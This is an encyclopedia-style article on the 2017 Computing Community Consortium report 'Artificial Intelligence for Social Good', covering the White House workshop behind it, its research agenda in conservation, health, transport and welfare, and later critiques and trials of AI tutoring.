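# The Computing Community Consortium report "Artificial Intelligence for Social Good" (Hager et al., 2017)

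## The 2016 White House workshop behind the report

*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* is a report by the computer scientist Gregory D. Hager and ten co-authors on how research in artificial intelligence (AI) could serve public needs in transport, conservation, health and welfare. "Social good" here means a better life for a broad population, even where the work brings no direct economic return. The report was published in March 2017 and grew out of a public workshop in Washington, D.C., on 7 June 2016. The workshop's sponsors were the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

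The CCC brings American computer scientists together to agree on long-range research problems, then tries to get research on them funded. It holds workshops, publishes the resulting reports and responds to federal agencies' requests for public comment. A CCC report is therefore partly a case for funding a line of work. OSTP, which dates from 1976, was an obvious audience because it advises the president on science and technology in policy and the federal budget. The CCC is itself funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that pays for much of the country's university research. *NSF Funds Four More Years of CCC Visioning* (Mackoul, 2026) announced a renewal of that funding to 2030.

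Hager is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on computer vision, robotics and medical uses of machine learning. He sat on the Computing Community Consortium's council from 2010 to 2017 and chaired it from 2014 to 2016, according to the consortium's *Former CCC Council Chair Gregory D. Hager Announced as Next NSF CISE* (2024). He was chair at the time of the workshop and past chair when the report appeared. NSF later chose him to head its computing directorate from 3 June 2024. Hager announced in a *Farewell Message* (2025) that he would step down on 9 May 2025 and return to Johns Hopkins.

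Two of the co-authors, Terah Lyons and Jason Schultz, worked at OSTP, and Ann Drobnis worked for the CCC. The other seven were university researchers: Fei Fang, Rayid Ghani, Amy Greenwald, David Parkes, Suchi Saria, Stephen Smith and Milind Tambe. Ghani and Saria had spoken at the workshop, and all the other authors had sat on its organising committee. The report's success stories were written largely by people who had helped to build the systems described. Smith had worked on traffic signals, Tambe and Fang on patrols against poachers, Saria on early warning of sepsis, and Ghani on several projects for city governments.

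### The workshop

The White House planned four workshops at first, as Darrow (2016), in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, reported on 3 May. OSTP ended up co-hosting five:

- law and governance, in Seattle on 24 May
- social good, in Washington on 7 June
- emerging topics, in Palo Alto on 23 June, as part of the Global Entrepreneurship Summit
- safety and control, in Pittsburgh on 28 June
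- social and economic effects, in New York on 7 July

Many accounts from 2016 count four sessions, leaving out the one in Palo Alto. Wright (2016), in *White House OSTP Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence*, still omitted it five days after it took place.

The Washington event ran from the morning into the early afternoon at the Willard InterContinental hotel. The programme on the Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence For Social Good* page lists thirteen speakers on four panels of 45 or 50 minutes each. The urban computing panel dealt mostly with transport. The environmental sustainability panel covered ecosystems, energy, poaching and tracking wild animals. The health panel had talks on combat surgery, mining social media for signs of illness, and hospital records. The final panel, on public welfare, included Ghani, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research and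 Roy Austin of the White House Domestic Policy Council.

Over 300 people attended the workshop, 75 of them from industry, and another 3,500 watched the livestream. A roundtable followed the public programme. The report lists 42 participants, including all eleven authors, officials from OSTP, NSF and the Departments of Defense and Energy, and employees of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. The list includes no organisation representing people whose lives such systems would affect, such as patients, tenants or defendants.

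*The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) describes a hopeful mood, but the speakers from government raised problems they already faced. Austin and the second keynote speaker, Lynn Overmann of OSTP, both described the difficulty of using AI programs with unintended biases in work on crime and policing. Wallach complained that computer scientists and social scientists often talk past each other. Overmann, who spoke about criminal justice, ended the day by offering an exchange, saying that her team needed AI researchers and the researchers needed the information her team had gathered.

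### Predictions, decisions and tests

Eric Horvitz, a director at Microsoft Research, gave the other keynote and spent much of it on hospitals. One of his examples, reported by GeekWire, concerned heart failure. About half of Americans hospitalized with the condition are readmitted within six months of discharge. Microsoft had developed a program, Readmissions Manager, that looked for patterns in admissions and medical data to identify the patients most likely to return.

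A program of this kind typically gives each patient a risk score, which estimates how likely a bad outcome is. To decide what to do about that risk, the hospital also needs to know how much a given action would change the outcome. Horvitz also gave the example of a hospital that spends $800 per patient on education, follow-up visits or other help. If this cuts readmissions by 35 percent, the hospital saves more than 13 percent of its costs.

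The arithmetic behind such a choice is short. Let *p* be a patient's chance of returning without help, *e* the share of returns that the help prevents, and *C* the cost of a return. Help at $800 a head pays for itself when

*p* × *e* × *C* > $800.

Suppose that a return costs $10,000. If the help prevents 35 percent of returns, Horvitz's figure, the hospital should help every patient whose risk is above about 23 percent. If it prevents only 10 percent, the threshold rises to 80 percent and hardly anyone qualifies, even though the risk scores are the same. The patients with the highest scores don't always gain most, since some may be too ill for a follow-up visit to make any difference, but a hospital that simply works down the list assumes that they do.

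A prediction can even lead to the wrong action. Crawford and Calo (2016), who helped to organise the White House workshops and wrote about them in *Nature* that October, describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations, but it classed patients with asthma as safe to send home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital's rule was to send these patients straight to intensive care, so its records seldom showed them needing further care, and the model learned from those records that they were safe. The prediction was reasonable while the hospital followed that rule, but a doctor who used it to decide who could do without intensive care would have removed the treatment that kept the risk low.

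The usual way to check a model would not catch this mistake. A practitioner divides a set of historical records in two. The program derives its rule from one part, the training set, and the practitioner measures how well that rule predicts the outcomes in the other part, the test set. This test is retrospective because every event in it has already happened. Such tests are quick and inexpensive, and a model that fails one is rarely worth pursuing. But the model in the pneumonia case would have passed, because the test set would have come from the same hospital, with the same rule about asthma.

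In a field test, people use the system in its real setting and researchers measure what happens, ideally against a similar group that goes without it. Crawford and Calo mention one from Chicago, where the city had used an algorithm to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A 2016 study found that the police became more likely to target certain people, but crime did not fall. Whether or not the predictions were accurate, acting on them did not produce the result the city wanted. Field tests also expose simpler oversights. Smith told the workshop that his group had forgotten about pedestrians in an early version of its traffic-light project.

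In 2016, Crawford and Calo considered this a general weakness of the field. They wrote that hospitals and courts were already using AI, but that there were no agreed methods for assessing its lasting effects on people.

### What reached policy first

A week after the workshop, Polhemus (2016) wrote in *Amy Greenwald Helps Coordinate The Inaugural Artificial Intelligence For Social Good Conference* that the organisers were preparing a summary for OSTP to use in shaping technology policy. OSTP asked the public for comments on AI in June and closed the call on 22 July. The CCC's response was one of the 161 that Felten and Lyons (2016) released on 6 September in *Public Input and Next Steps*. The next day, Wright (2016) promised in *The Future of AI* that the CCC would publish a more thorough report later in the fall.

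On 12 October, while that report was still unfinished, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. Its chapter on AI for the public good drew directly on the Washington talks, and two of the chapter's footnotes cite slides from them. The chapter covers the treatment of combat wounds, the identification of individual whales and African animals in photographs, patrols against poachers, and traffic management that had cut waiting times, energy use and emissions "by as much as 25 percent in some places". In *White House OSTP Report*, a post written with CCC staff, Hager (2016) noted with satisfaction that the White House report included all four of the workshop's themes.

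That is not an independent endorsement, because Ed Felten of OSTP, who had helped to organise the workshop, co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the White House report, and Lyons was the subcommittee's executive secretary. In at least one place, the council also overlooked the difference between a good prediction and a good result. It credited predictive methods with having reduced hospital-acquired infections at Johns Hopkins, but the paper it cited, by Saria and colleagues, presents an early-warning score for septic shock, which does not by itself show that fewer patients fall ill.

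The first two of the report's 23 recommendations come at the end of this chapter. In Recommendation 1, the council encouraged private and public institutions to examine how they could responsibly use AI to benefit society. It addressed in particular social justice and public policy institutions that do not normally work with advanced technology, and suggested that they form partnerships with AI researchers. The institutions would contribute the problem and their experience of it, and the researchers would contribute the methods. One of the council's examples is Ghani's programme at the University of Chicago, which he had presented at the workshop and which trained people to do this kind of work. The recommendation is mildly worded, has no budget or deadline, and leaves open who would pay for a small agency's share of the work.

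Recommendation 2 concerned training data, the records from which a machine-learning program derives its rules. The council recommended that federal agencies prioritise open training data and open data standards, and emphasise the release of data sets that would help with social problems. It suggested an "Open Data for AI" initiative to release a significant number of government data sets. Common formats would let researchers combine records from several agencies without converting them first. The council limited the idea to data that agencies could release without harming personal privacy or trade secrets. That restriction is small for weather or satellite images but large for the medical, police and school records about identifiable people that speakers on the health and public welfare panels relied on.

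In the covering letter, John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence equal to a human's within 20 years. The council said expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and concluded that worries about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy. It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the worries were justified: address existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term ones. Ten years into that 20-year period, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

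The CCC released its own report on 23 March 2017, and Wright (2017) announced it in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Social Good*. President Obama had left office two months earlier, so the officials the organisers had begun writing for were no longer in government to use it. Four days after the release, a symposium with the same title, also co-sponsored by the CCC, opened at Stanford University. This may be why some writers date the workshop to 2017. The authors posted the report on arXiv, the open archive of scientific papers, in January 2019.

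## What the report asked AI researchers to work on

Hager and colleagues wrote mainly for other researchers. They argued that AI could do a great deal of good, depending partly on which questions inspire young people entering the field. Much of the public discussion at the time was about the ethical, legal and safety problems that future systems might cause. Hager and colleagues considered work on those problems legitimate, but warned against ignoring the benefits AI was already producing or could soon produce.

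The report defines work for "social good" as work that need not bring a direct economic return and that belongs to areas AI research had mostly neglected, such as education, safety, health and living conditions. This definition classifies projects by subject rather than result, so a program that predicts which families will become homeless counts whether or not it helps any of them. Some of the report's own examples fit the definition only loosely. Better traffic lights, for instance, have an obvious economic return, since the report puts the cost of traffic congestion in US cities at over $160 billion a year.

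The report asked researchers to start from practical problems and take their scientific questions from them. One example is work with social networks in poor communities, where many people lack reliable access to a phone. Researchers there have only a partial record of who knows whom, so they have to work out how to plan with much of the network missing, a problem they would not meet if they began with a complete data set. Such research is slow. The report wanted researchers to measure what a system achieved in the field, and acknowledged that this seldom fits the six-month cycle of AI conferences.

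### Near-term benefits and long-term safety

"Artificial Intelligence for Social Good" argues for putting near-term benefits first because people are suffering now from problems that AI might ease. According to the report, almost 9,000 children in Chicago may have come into contact with dangerous levels of lead in 2013, and the city could not afford to inspect all 200,000 of its older buildings. Researchers can try a remedy for a problem like this, see whether it works and correct it. The report also argues that present choices about what to use AI for will shape the technology later.

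People who put long-term safety first worry about irreversible mistakes. Engineers can retime a bad traffic light, but the people running an AI system might be unable to correct it or switch it off if it became much more capable than they are and pursued the wrong goals. Researchers would have to solve that problem beforehand, without trial and error. On this view, demand from hospitals, cities and companies will produce useful applications anyway, while safety research has few customers and needs talented people more.

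Much of the disagreement is about how soon such systems might arrive and whether safety research done long in advance would still apply to them. Hager and colleagues did not argue either point. OSTP covered safety and control in a separate workshop in Pittsburgh.

### From data to decisions in conservation

The report's most complete research plan, in its chapter on sustainability, is to collect data, build models from them, choose a policy, monitor what happens, and then revise the models and the policy. The other chapters have looser versions of this plan. Three of the conservation examples are about providing land for birds.

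The red-cockaded woodpecker is an endangered bird of the southeastern United States that nests in old, living pines. In *Maximizing the Spread of Cascades Using Network Design*, Sheldon, Dilkina and colleagues (2012) studied which land to buy for it on a limited budget. Their study area had 443 parcels and almost 2,500 possible territories, of which birds occupied only 63. They wanted as many territories as possible to be occupied after 100 years.

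In their model, birds from an occupied territory can colonise an empty one each year, with a probability that depends on distance. Each local population also has a 29 percent chance of dying out in any year. Calculating the expected result exactly is impractical even for a single purchase plan, so the computer simulates a number of possible futures in advance, drawing at random which colonisations and extinctions occur. It then looks for the set of parcels *S* that would have done best on average, which means maximising

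(1/*N*) × [*F*₁(*S*) + … + *F*ₙ(*S*)], where *n* = *N* and the cost of *S* is at most *B*.

Here *N* is the number of simulated futures, *F*₁(*S*) is the number of territories occupied at the end of the first future, and *B* is the budget. Ten futures were enough to find a plan close to the best possible. With a budget of $398 million, that plan led to an average of about 688 occupied territories, compared with an estimated upper limit of 696 for any plan.

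A much simpler rule, repeatedly buying the parcel that adds most for its price, did nearly as well on the real map because a large block of protected but empty land lay close to the birds. The researchers then altered the map to put that land farther away. The simple rule still selected parcels around the existing population, since no single parcel on the way to the distant block added much by itself, while the full method selected a corridor to the block. Sheldon and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about real woodpeckers because they had not checked some of their assumptions against the bird's ecology.

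Migrating birds may need a piece of land for only a few weeks. California's Central Valley has lost more than 95 percent of its natural wetlands, and most rice farmers there drain their fields at the end of January, just before the shorebird migration peaks. Axelson (2014), in *Moneyball for Shorebirds*, describes how the Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, rented habitat in the valley. Scientists used checklists that birdwatchers had uploaded to the eBird database to predict where the birds would gather, and compared the predictions with satellite images of surface water. The charity then held a reverse auction, in which farmers named their price for flooding their fields and the charity chose among the offers. In the first season, 40 farmers flooded more than 10,000 acres for four to eight weeks at a time. Protecting the land permanently would have cost $3,000 to $4,000 an acre.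 The rent was a small fraction of that, although the charity has to pay again each season.

Axelson reports ten times as many shorebirds on these fields in March as in other areas. The scientists published their own results in *Dynamic conservation for migratory species* (2017), and a summary by eBird gives a lower figure of five times the density. Both figures show that birds used the water, but not how many more of them survived the journey. The Nature Conservancy's *BirdReturns* reports that 200 growers and wetland managers provided 180,000 acres in the programme's first decade.

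Sea-level rise makes planning harder because the best sites may disappear. *Adapting environmental management to uncertain but inevitable change* (Nicol et al., 2015) plans habitat for shorebirds that migrate between East Asia and Australasia. Its method accounts for several future scenarios and uses each new observation to improve the plan as conditions change. In the paper's calculations, the method protected 25,000 more birds a year than the best method that assumed stable conditions, but this is a projection that will take decades to check.

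### Planning for bad outcomes

Conservation plans usually aim for the best average result, as the woodpecker plan does. Hager and colleagues thought this unwise when a policy could lead to extinction or economic catastrophe. They called for risk-sensitive planning, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose ten futures are equally likely. Plan A costs 2 in nine of them and 30 in the tenth, while plan B always costs 6.

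| | Average cost | Cost in the worst tenth of futures |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 4.8 | 30 |
| Plan B | 6 | 6 |

A planner who looks only at the average chooses A, while one who looks only at the worst tenth chooses B. Most people would want to consider both, and in this example giving the worst tenth just 5 percent of the weight, with the other 95 percent on the average, is enough to change the choice to B, because A then scores 6.06. The choice based on the average alone also depends on how likely the bad future is. If its probability is 15 percent instead of 10, plan A's average rises to 6.2 and B is better by that measure too.

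The average of the worst tenth of outcomes is an example of conditional value-at-risk, a measure common in finance and engineering. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015), which the report cites on this point, applies the measure to planning. It is harder to use when a plan involves a series of decisions. The standard method works backwards from the last decision, finding the best choice at each stage. This works for averages, but *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that the principle behind it fails for conditional value-at-risk. A choice that looks safe at one stage may not be part of the safest overall plan.

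This kind of calculation can't protect against a future that nobody thought to include. The report therefore proposed "precautionary monitoring", which means measuring many things besides those a policy should change, to notice side effects that the model left out. For the rice fields, this could mean recording harvests and groundwater as well as birds. One farmer told Axelson that flooding his land left him four weeks for seeding instead of eight. But wide monitoring is expensive, and the report acknowledged that many conservation projects depended on volunteers, donations and grants that might not last. It also produces false alarms, because some measurements will change by chance.

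### Aims in transport, health and public welfare

In transport, the report asked for traffic lights that respond to traffic as it arrives, and fleets of small vehicles that take people to and from public transport on request. It also asked for models that cover pedestrians, cyclists, cars and buses together, and for research on how people change their habits when travel becomes easier. A city could test much of this by measuring journey times, waiting times and emissions before and after a change. The report's starting figures need care, however, because it states that congestion in US cities adds 50 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere each year, which is more than the whole world emits from fossil fuels.

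In health, the long-range goal was a "learning healthcare system". It would gather all the available data about a person, build models from them, help to choose a treatment, record the result and learn from it. The report proposed extending this from treating disease to keeping people out of hospital, by adding genetic, social and law enforcement data to medical records. A doctor might ask such a system how a patient's illness would develop on either of two drugs. Past records alone may not answer that question, for the same reason that they misled the pneumonia model, so the report also called for research on methods that separate causes from coincidences. Researchers can test a single tool for choosing treatments by comparing patients whose doctors use it with patients whose doctors don't, but the report gives no way to measure whether a whole healthcare system has learned.

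Several of the public welfare aims were also modest and testable. A model could identify students who were unlikely to graduate on time, or houses likely to fall into disrepair, and staff could then see whether early help or inspections made a difference. The report's "grand challenge" was much more ambitious. It called for tools that would find the causes of social problems, propose policies and predict their consequences, including effects that cross from education into health or policing.

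That goal was too broad to test as stated. To check one proposal, a government would have to adopt it in some places and not in others, then wait for the effects. The authors recognised that these might take years or decades to appear and that a controlled trial might be impossible. They recommended long projects with intermediate goals, but did not say what those goals should be for the grand challenge.

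### What general-purpose models changed

"Artificial Intelligence for Social Good" predicted that AI would have many uses no one could yet imagine, but most of its agenda assumed a separate system for each problem. Researchers and a local partner would collect the data and fit a model to them. In education, the model would find students who were falling behind, and people would teach them. The report did not predict general-purpose models, which a company trains on a vast range of material and people use for all kinds of tasks by giving them written instructions. Such a model can do some of the teaching itself, and a school needs no research team to use one.

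Two trials published in 2026 tested this in mathematics lessons. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned half of the 48 classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned each lesson, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

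Google DeepMind announced the result in June in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), equating it with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That comparison uses typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where students often learn little in a year. The estimated effect is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. An outside firm set and scored the tests, but Google was testing its own product. The trial also can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the new devices and lesson format. Students who were already good at mathematics gained most.

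Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found much smaller gains in a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly assigned whole grades to use Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during daily remedial sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without the tutor. Khan, the organisation's founder and chief executive, wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* about the result. He instead emphasised the paper's estimated gain of 0.14 for students who took part for a full year.

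Almost every student in Tennessee tried the tutor, but the typical student sent it a message in only about one in six of the sessions where they got something wrong. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that it was ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way". In Sierra Leone, teachers built the lesson around the AI, while in Tennessee students had to decide to ask for help. This may explain part of the gap, although the trials also differed in their students and in the lessons the comparison groups received. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside the exercises, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

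## What the report says on data, fairness and deployment, and how critics respond

Hager and colleagues expected biased data to cause problems for many projects even before anyone built a model. Birdwatchers choose where to go, so a database like eBird can show more birds in popular places even if no more birds live there. Tourists and tour operators choose where people photograph wildlife. Game wardens vary their routes to stay unpredictable, and they find snares only where they walk. Medical records may lack information on conditions that insurers do not reimburse. A model trained on such records without correction will partly reflect the behavior of the people who kept them.

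Record-keeping can also change without warning. If insurers start covering a condition, recorded cases will rise even though no more people are ill, and a model trained on the older records will make errors on the new ones. Hager and colleagues warned that this could cause harm, and asked researchers to measure how well a model built in one place works in another.

One remedy is to collect better data. Hager and colleagues mentioned events such as eBird's Global Big Day, which encourage volunteers to gather less biased data. They also wanted software that plans anti-poaching patrols to account for what wardens would learn. A warden who visits an area where the model predicts no poaching may waste a day, but without such visits nobody would discover if the model was wrong.

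The other remedy is a measurement model, an explicit description of how the data came to be recorded. Suppose that a park has *N* zebras and a survey photographs each one with probability *p*. On average, the survey will find

*n* = *N* × *p*.

If a photo survey finds 30 zebras, the park may have 60, each with a one-in-two chance of being photographed, or 300, each with a one-in-ten chance. Both explanations fit the count equally well, so *N*, the number of zebras in the park, is not identifiable from the count alone.

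A second survey helps if researchers can recognise individual zebras, and one image-matching project in the report does this from their stripes. The expected number of zebras that appear in both surveys is *m* = *N* × *p*², so

*p* = *m* / *n* and *N* = *n*² / *m*.

If each survey finds 30 zebras and 15 appear in both, *p* is one half and *N* is 60. This assumes that the surveys are independent and that every zebra is equally easy to photograph. If part of the herd never goes near a road, both surveys will miss it, and 60 will be the number of zebras near roads.

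Hager and colleagues described this difficulty. Researchers who use a measurement model infer the quantity they care about instead of observing it, so they have to ask whether the data determine its value and what the inferred number refers to. Hospital records are harder to correct than zebra counts because a condition that goes unrecorded at one visit will probably go unrecorded at the next for the same reason.

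### Fairness without a measure

Hager and colleagues traced unfairness largely to biased data, which could lead an algorithm to "racist or sexist inferences". Users might not notice these inferences if nobody could inspect the algorithm's reasoning. The researchers therefore called for interpretable and transparent models, but they did not define fairness or propose a way to measure it.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had shown why this is hard in September 2016, six months before the report came out. They considered three requirements for a risk score. First, scores should match the actual rate of the bad outcome in every group, so that 60 percent of the people with a score of 60 percent have it. Second, people who will not have the outcome should get the same average score in every group. Third, people who will have the outcome should also get the same average score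 in every group. If the outcome is more common in one group than another, no score can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly.

An invented example with two groups of 100 people shows the conflict.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the bad outcome | 50 | 20 |
| People with a score of 60 percent | 80, of whom 48 have the outcome | 20, of whom 12 have it |
| People with a score of 10 percent | 20, of whom 2 have the outcome | 80, of whom 8 have it |
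| High scores among people without the outcome | 32 of 50 (64 percent) | 8 of 80 (10 percent) |

A given score means the same thing in both groups, but people in group A who would have been fine are more than six times as likely to get a high score as such people in the other group. This disparity can arise without biased data, and a city that published every detail of its model would still have to choose which kind of unfairness to accept.

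### Privacy and joined records

Hager and colleagues treated privacy mainly as a research problem. They wanted methods that protect people even after someone combines several data sets, and ways to audit how organisations use data. They also wanted to combine a great deal of data. One proposal was to join school, employment and health records to find women at risk of "adverse birth events" and men under stress from long-term health and employment problems. Another would use public data and "the growing body of surveillance data" to identify people in danger of becoming homeless or going to prison. A third would use social-media feeds and school records to find groups of students at risk of falling behind. They called the lack of platforms for joining tax, police, education and health records "an enormous barrier to progress".

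Technical protections help with only some of these uses. A city deciding which neighbourhoods need a clinic can work with totals without names, but a caseworker who is going to visit a pregnant woman has to know who she is. The woman's privacy then depends on rules about who may see her score and what they may do with it. Hager and colleagues asked for rules on the custody of medical records, including penalties, but did not discuss whether people could refuse to have their records joined.

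The purpose of a data set can also change. In *AI for Not Bad*, Moore (2019) describes data that officials first used to better distribute resources to parolees and later used to predict which offenders would commit new crimes. A database of people at risk of going to prison could help social workers offer support, but the police could use the same list to decide whom to watch.

### Putting a system to use

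Hager and colleagues expected deployment to be difficult even with good data. Few AI researchers had experience with public welfare, and few officials had worked with researchers. Each pilot project would depend on local conditions. For example, a survey of infant health might show where lead poisoning was a serious risk, but one city might remove the lead while another could only warn families or help them move. In remote places, software might have to run on a phone with an unreliable connection. Some effects would take years to appear.

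Researchers still describe many of these problems. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 researchers, most of them at universities in the global north. One had spent months on a project before the partner organisation realised it had never collected the necessary data. Another had given conservation organisations grants to hire people to maintain a system, but the organisations still couldn't keep it going. Majumdar and colleagues cite an estimate that 72 percent of such projects never leave research and development.

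Hager and colleagues hoped that some projects would support themselves, such as a network of African weather stations that planned to sell its data to insurers and commodity traders. A homeless shelter has no comparable product, and it should not sell its clients' records.

"Artificial Intelligence for Social Good" describes many of the systems as decision aids, which advise a person who still makes the decision. It says that, out of respect for people's autonomy, the human should be in charge wherever the human has better control or knowledge. It leaves the rest of the boundary between human and machine to future research, including what should happen when the machine has better information. One researcher in Majumdar and colleagues' study had built an elaborate interface because a partner wanted more control over a system. Once the staff trusted the system's output, they no longer needed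 most of the controls, although the researcher thought they would never have adopted the system without them. The staff therefore left more to the system as they came to trust it, which is safe only if its advice deserves that trust.

### The recommendations and what followed

The report has no numbered list of recommendations, but its main requests fall into four groups:

- Funders should pay for many small local pilots, shared data platforms and test beds, and programmes that train researchers and officials to work together.
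- Conferences should publish and reward research that measures results in the field.
- Governments and hospitals should settle who controls medical records and how to audit their use. Hospitals that share data should get something in return, such as predictions that help them manage their resources.
- Cities and regulators should "lower the standards for testing" new AI technologies and transport models.

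The last request, to lower the standards for approving trials, is the most surprising. Hager and colleagues wanted cities to try out transport policies before adopting them in full, and thought cities might first need to address the "psychological concerns" that radical changes raise. Easier approval makes sense for trials of bus routes or traffic-light timings, which a city can reverse in a day. The case is much weaker for autonomous vehicles, which the same chapter welcomes, because a failed test could injure someone who never agreed to take part. The report doesn't specify which standards to lower, or by how much.

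Conferences have done much of what the report asked. In 2019 the organisers of NeurIPS's *Joint Workshop on AI for Social Good*, who included Fang, still complained that researchers lacked incentives and venues for work on social impact. Two major AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, now have special tracks for it. But Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that the tracks' criteria most clearly favour projects that both invent a new method and put it to use. This gives researchers a reason to steer a partner towards problems that need a new method, even when a standard one would help more. One of Majumdar's interviewees admitted adding "unnecessary methodological improvements" to papers to get fieldwork published.

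Wilder and Zhou also found that the field often treats deployment as the final goal, without demanding rigorous evidence that the system helped anyone. Hager and colleagues had wanted conferences to reward that evidence. Wilder and Zhou recommend comparing each model with a prediction from a single variable, which sometimes does about as well and is much easier for a small charity to maintain. These complaints come from inside the field. Wilder and Amulya Yadav, one of Majumdar's co-authors, helped to organise the 2017 Stanford symposium, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *AAAI Symposium on AI for Social Good* (2017).

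Public funding has followed the report only in part. Ellen Zegura, who was acting in Hager's former post at NSF, announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a coordinating hub in a newsletter to computer scientists. NSF had also chosen ten data sets for a shared national research resource and awarded planning grants for test beds in areas such as disaster response and transport. These resemble the platforms and test beds in the report, but the data sets cover subjects such as microbes and terrain, and planning grants do not fund pilots. Zegura presented the programmes as support for the White House's AI Action Plan and acknowledged a "challenging fiscal environment".

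Joint training has continued on a small scale. Clopath, De Winne and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Social Good (Dagstuhl Seminar 24082)*, describe a week-long seminar in Germany in 2024, the third with the same title. AI researchers worked there with charities and other non-governmental organisations on technical problems the organisations already had.

### Arguments about the word "good"

Moore, who worked at an AI institute in Mumbai, objects to defining social good by subject area, as Hager and colleagues largely did. Moore proposes a stricter test, under which a project should empower people, address the structural causes of oppression, and do at least as much good as other uses of similar resources. The test should also count hidden harms, such as the energy used to train a model and the poorly paid work of labelling data. Moore suggests that practitioners who won't commit to an explicit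 definition of good should call their work "AI for not bad".

The new name would not settle much, since people who disagree about what is good will also disagree about what is bad. Moore also considers the objection that words such as "energy" and "manufacturing" are vague too and cause no trouble. He answers that "good" lets people feel pleased with work that may waste resources or prop up an unjust system. That is a reason to check results, and a better definition can't replace those checks. The test of similar resources is the most useful part of the proposal because researchers can apply it in a field test, for instance by comparing a predictive model with spending the same money on more inspectors.

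Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, shows how widely the label "social good" can be applied. One of his examples is a study of police officers at risk of misconduct, which Hager and colleagues praised and which aimed to make the police more accountable. Another is a project to classify gang crimes from police data at the University of Southern California, where Tambe then worked. People who distrust the police might welcome the first project and fear the second, though both count as work for social good.

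Green's other argument, in *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019), is about the direction of reform. He compares the field to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment, as the simple rule for buying woodpecker habitat did. His main example is cash bail in the United States, where defendants pay to stay free until trial. Some reformers wanted to replace it with risk scores, while others wanted to end pretrial detention. Green argues that the scores can make detention look more legitimate and so harder to abolish. In a later version of the essay, he notes that the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long supported the scores, turned against them in February 2020.

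This argument is persuasive when people dispute the practice itself, as they do with detention. It has less force against a list of houses to inspect for lead, because nobody defends lead paint and inspecting the worst houses this year doesn't stop a city from paying to clear the rest later. Green accepts that small reforms can be valuable, but wants researchers to compare them with other reforms as well as with the status quo. Penguin Random House describes his 2026 book, *Algorithmic Realism*, as a practical guide for data scientists who want to serve social justice.

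Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues (2021), practitioners most of whom worked at Microsoft, give a more direct reply in *Becoming Good at AI for Good*. They rely on partner organisations to help define a good outcome for each project. This is workable and avoids needing a single definition that fits projects on both whales and hospitals. But a partner can also be a police department, whose idea of a good outcome may differ from that of the people it stops.

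Newer work suggests that the vagueness persists. Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, surveyed 112 papers on AI agents for social good, systems that plan or act towards a goal. They found that 73 percent of the papers named no place where the system would operate. Between 37 and 40 percent of papers on health or the environment named one, compared with 13 percent of papers on institutions and social policy, although laws and governments differ more between countries than diseases do. Only a quarter of the 112 papers reported a deployment or even a small test. The survey relied on titles and abstracts, so some papers may have given these details in the full text.

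### Who defines the problem

Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, argue that the people a system will affect should decide what counts as good. They reject judging a project by its total benefit, because a large gain for the majority can hide a serious loss for a minority. They prefer the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which asks what people are actually able to do and be. A contact-tracing app, for example, may improve public health overall while reducing some groups' privacy much more than others'. On this view, researchers should bring those groups in as partners from the start and give priority to their input.

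Partners often come in later than that. Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Come to us first*, interviewed 16 people from charities, international organisations and government services about 14 AI projects. Many had expected a working system, but only two projects produced one. In both, the organisation had approached the technology team with a specific need, and one of the systems used a simple linear regression. Early involvement plausibly made the difference, but 14 projects are too few to show this, and organisations that know what they need may also be better at putting a system to use. Lin and colleagues also blame a lack of money and conflicting incentives. One interviewee said research labs stop once they have finished their paper.

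In the report's partial defence, Hager and colleagues called for "deep, intimate, and sustained interaction" between researchers and the target community, and considered designing around users essential for adoption. They also recognised that a government's options depend on whether the people involved are willing. But they mostly imagined communities responding to a project. They wanted researchers to educate the public about AI and to adjust their solutions to the "perception, trust, and compliance of the target population". They didn't propose letting a community choose the problem or reject the project.

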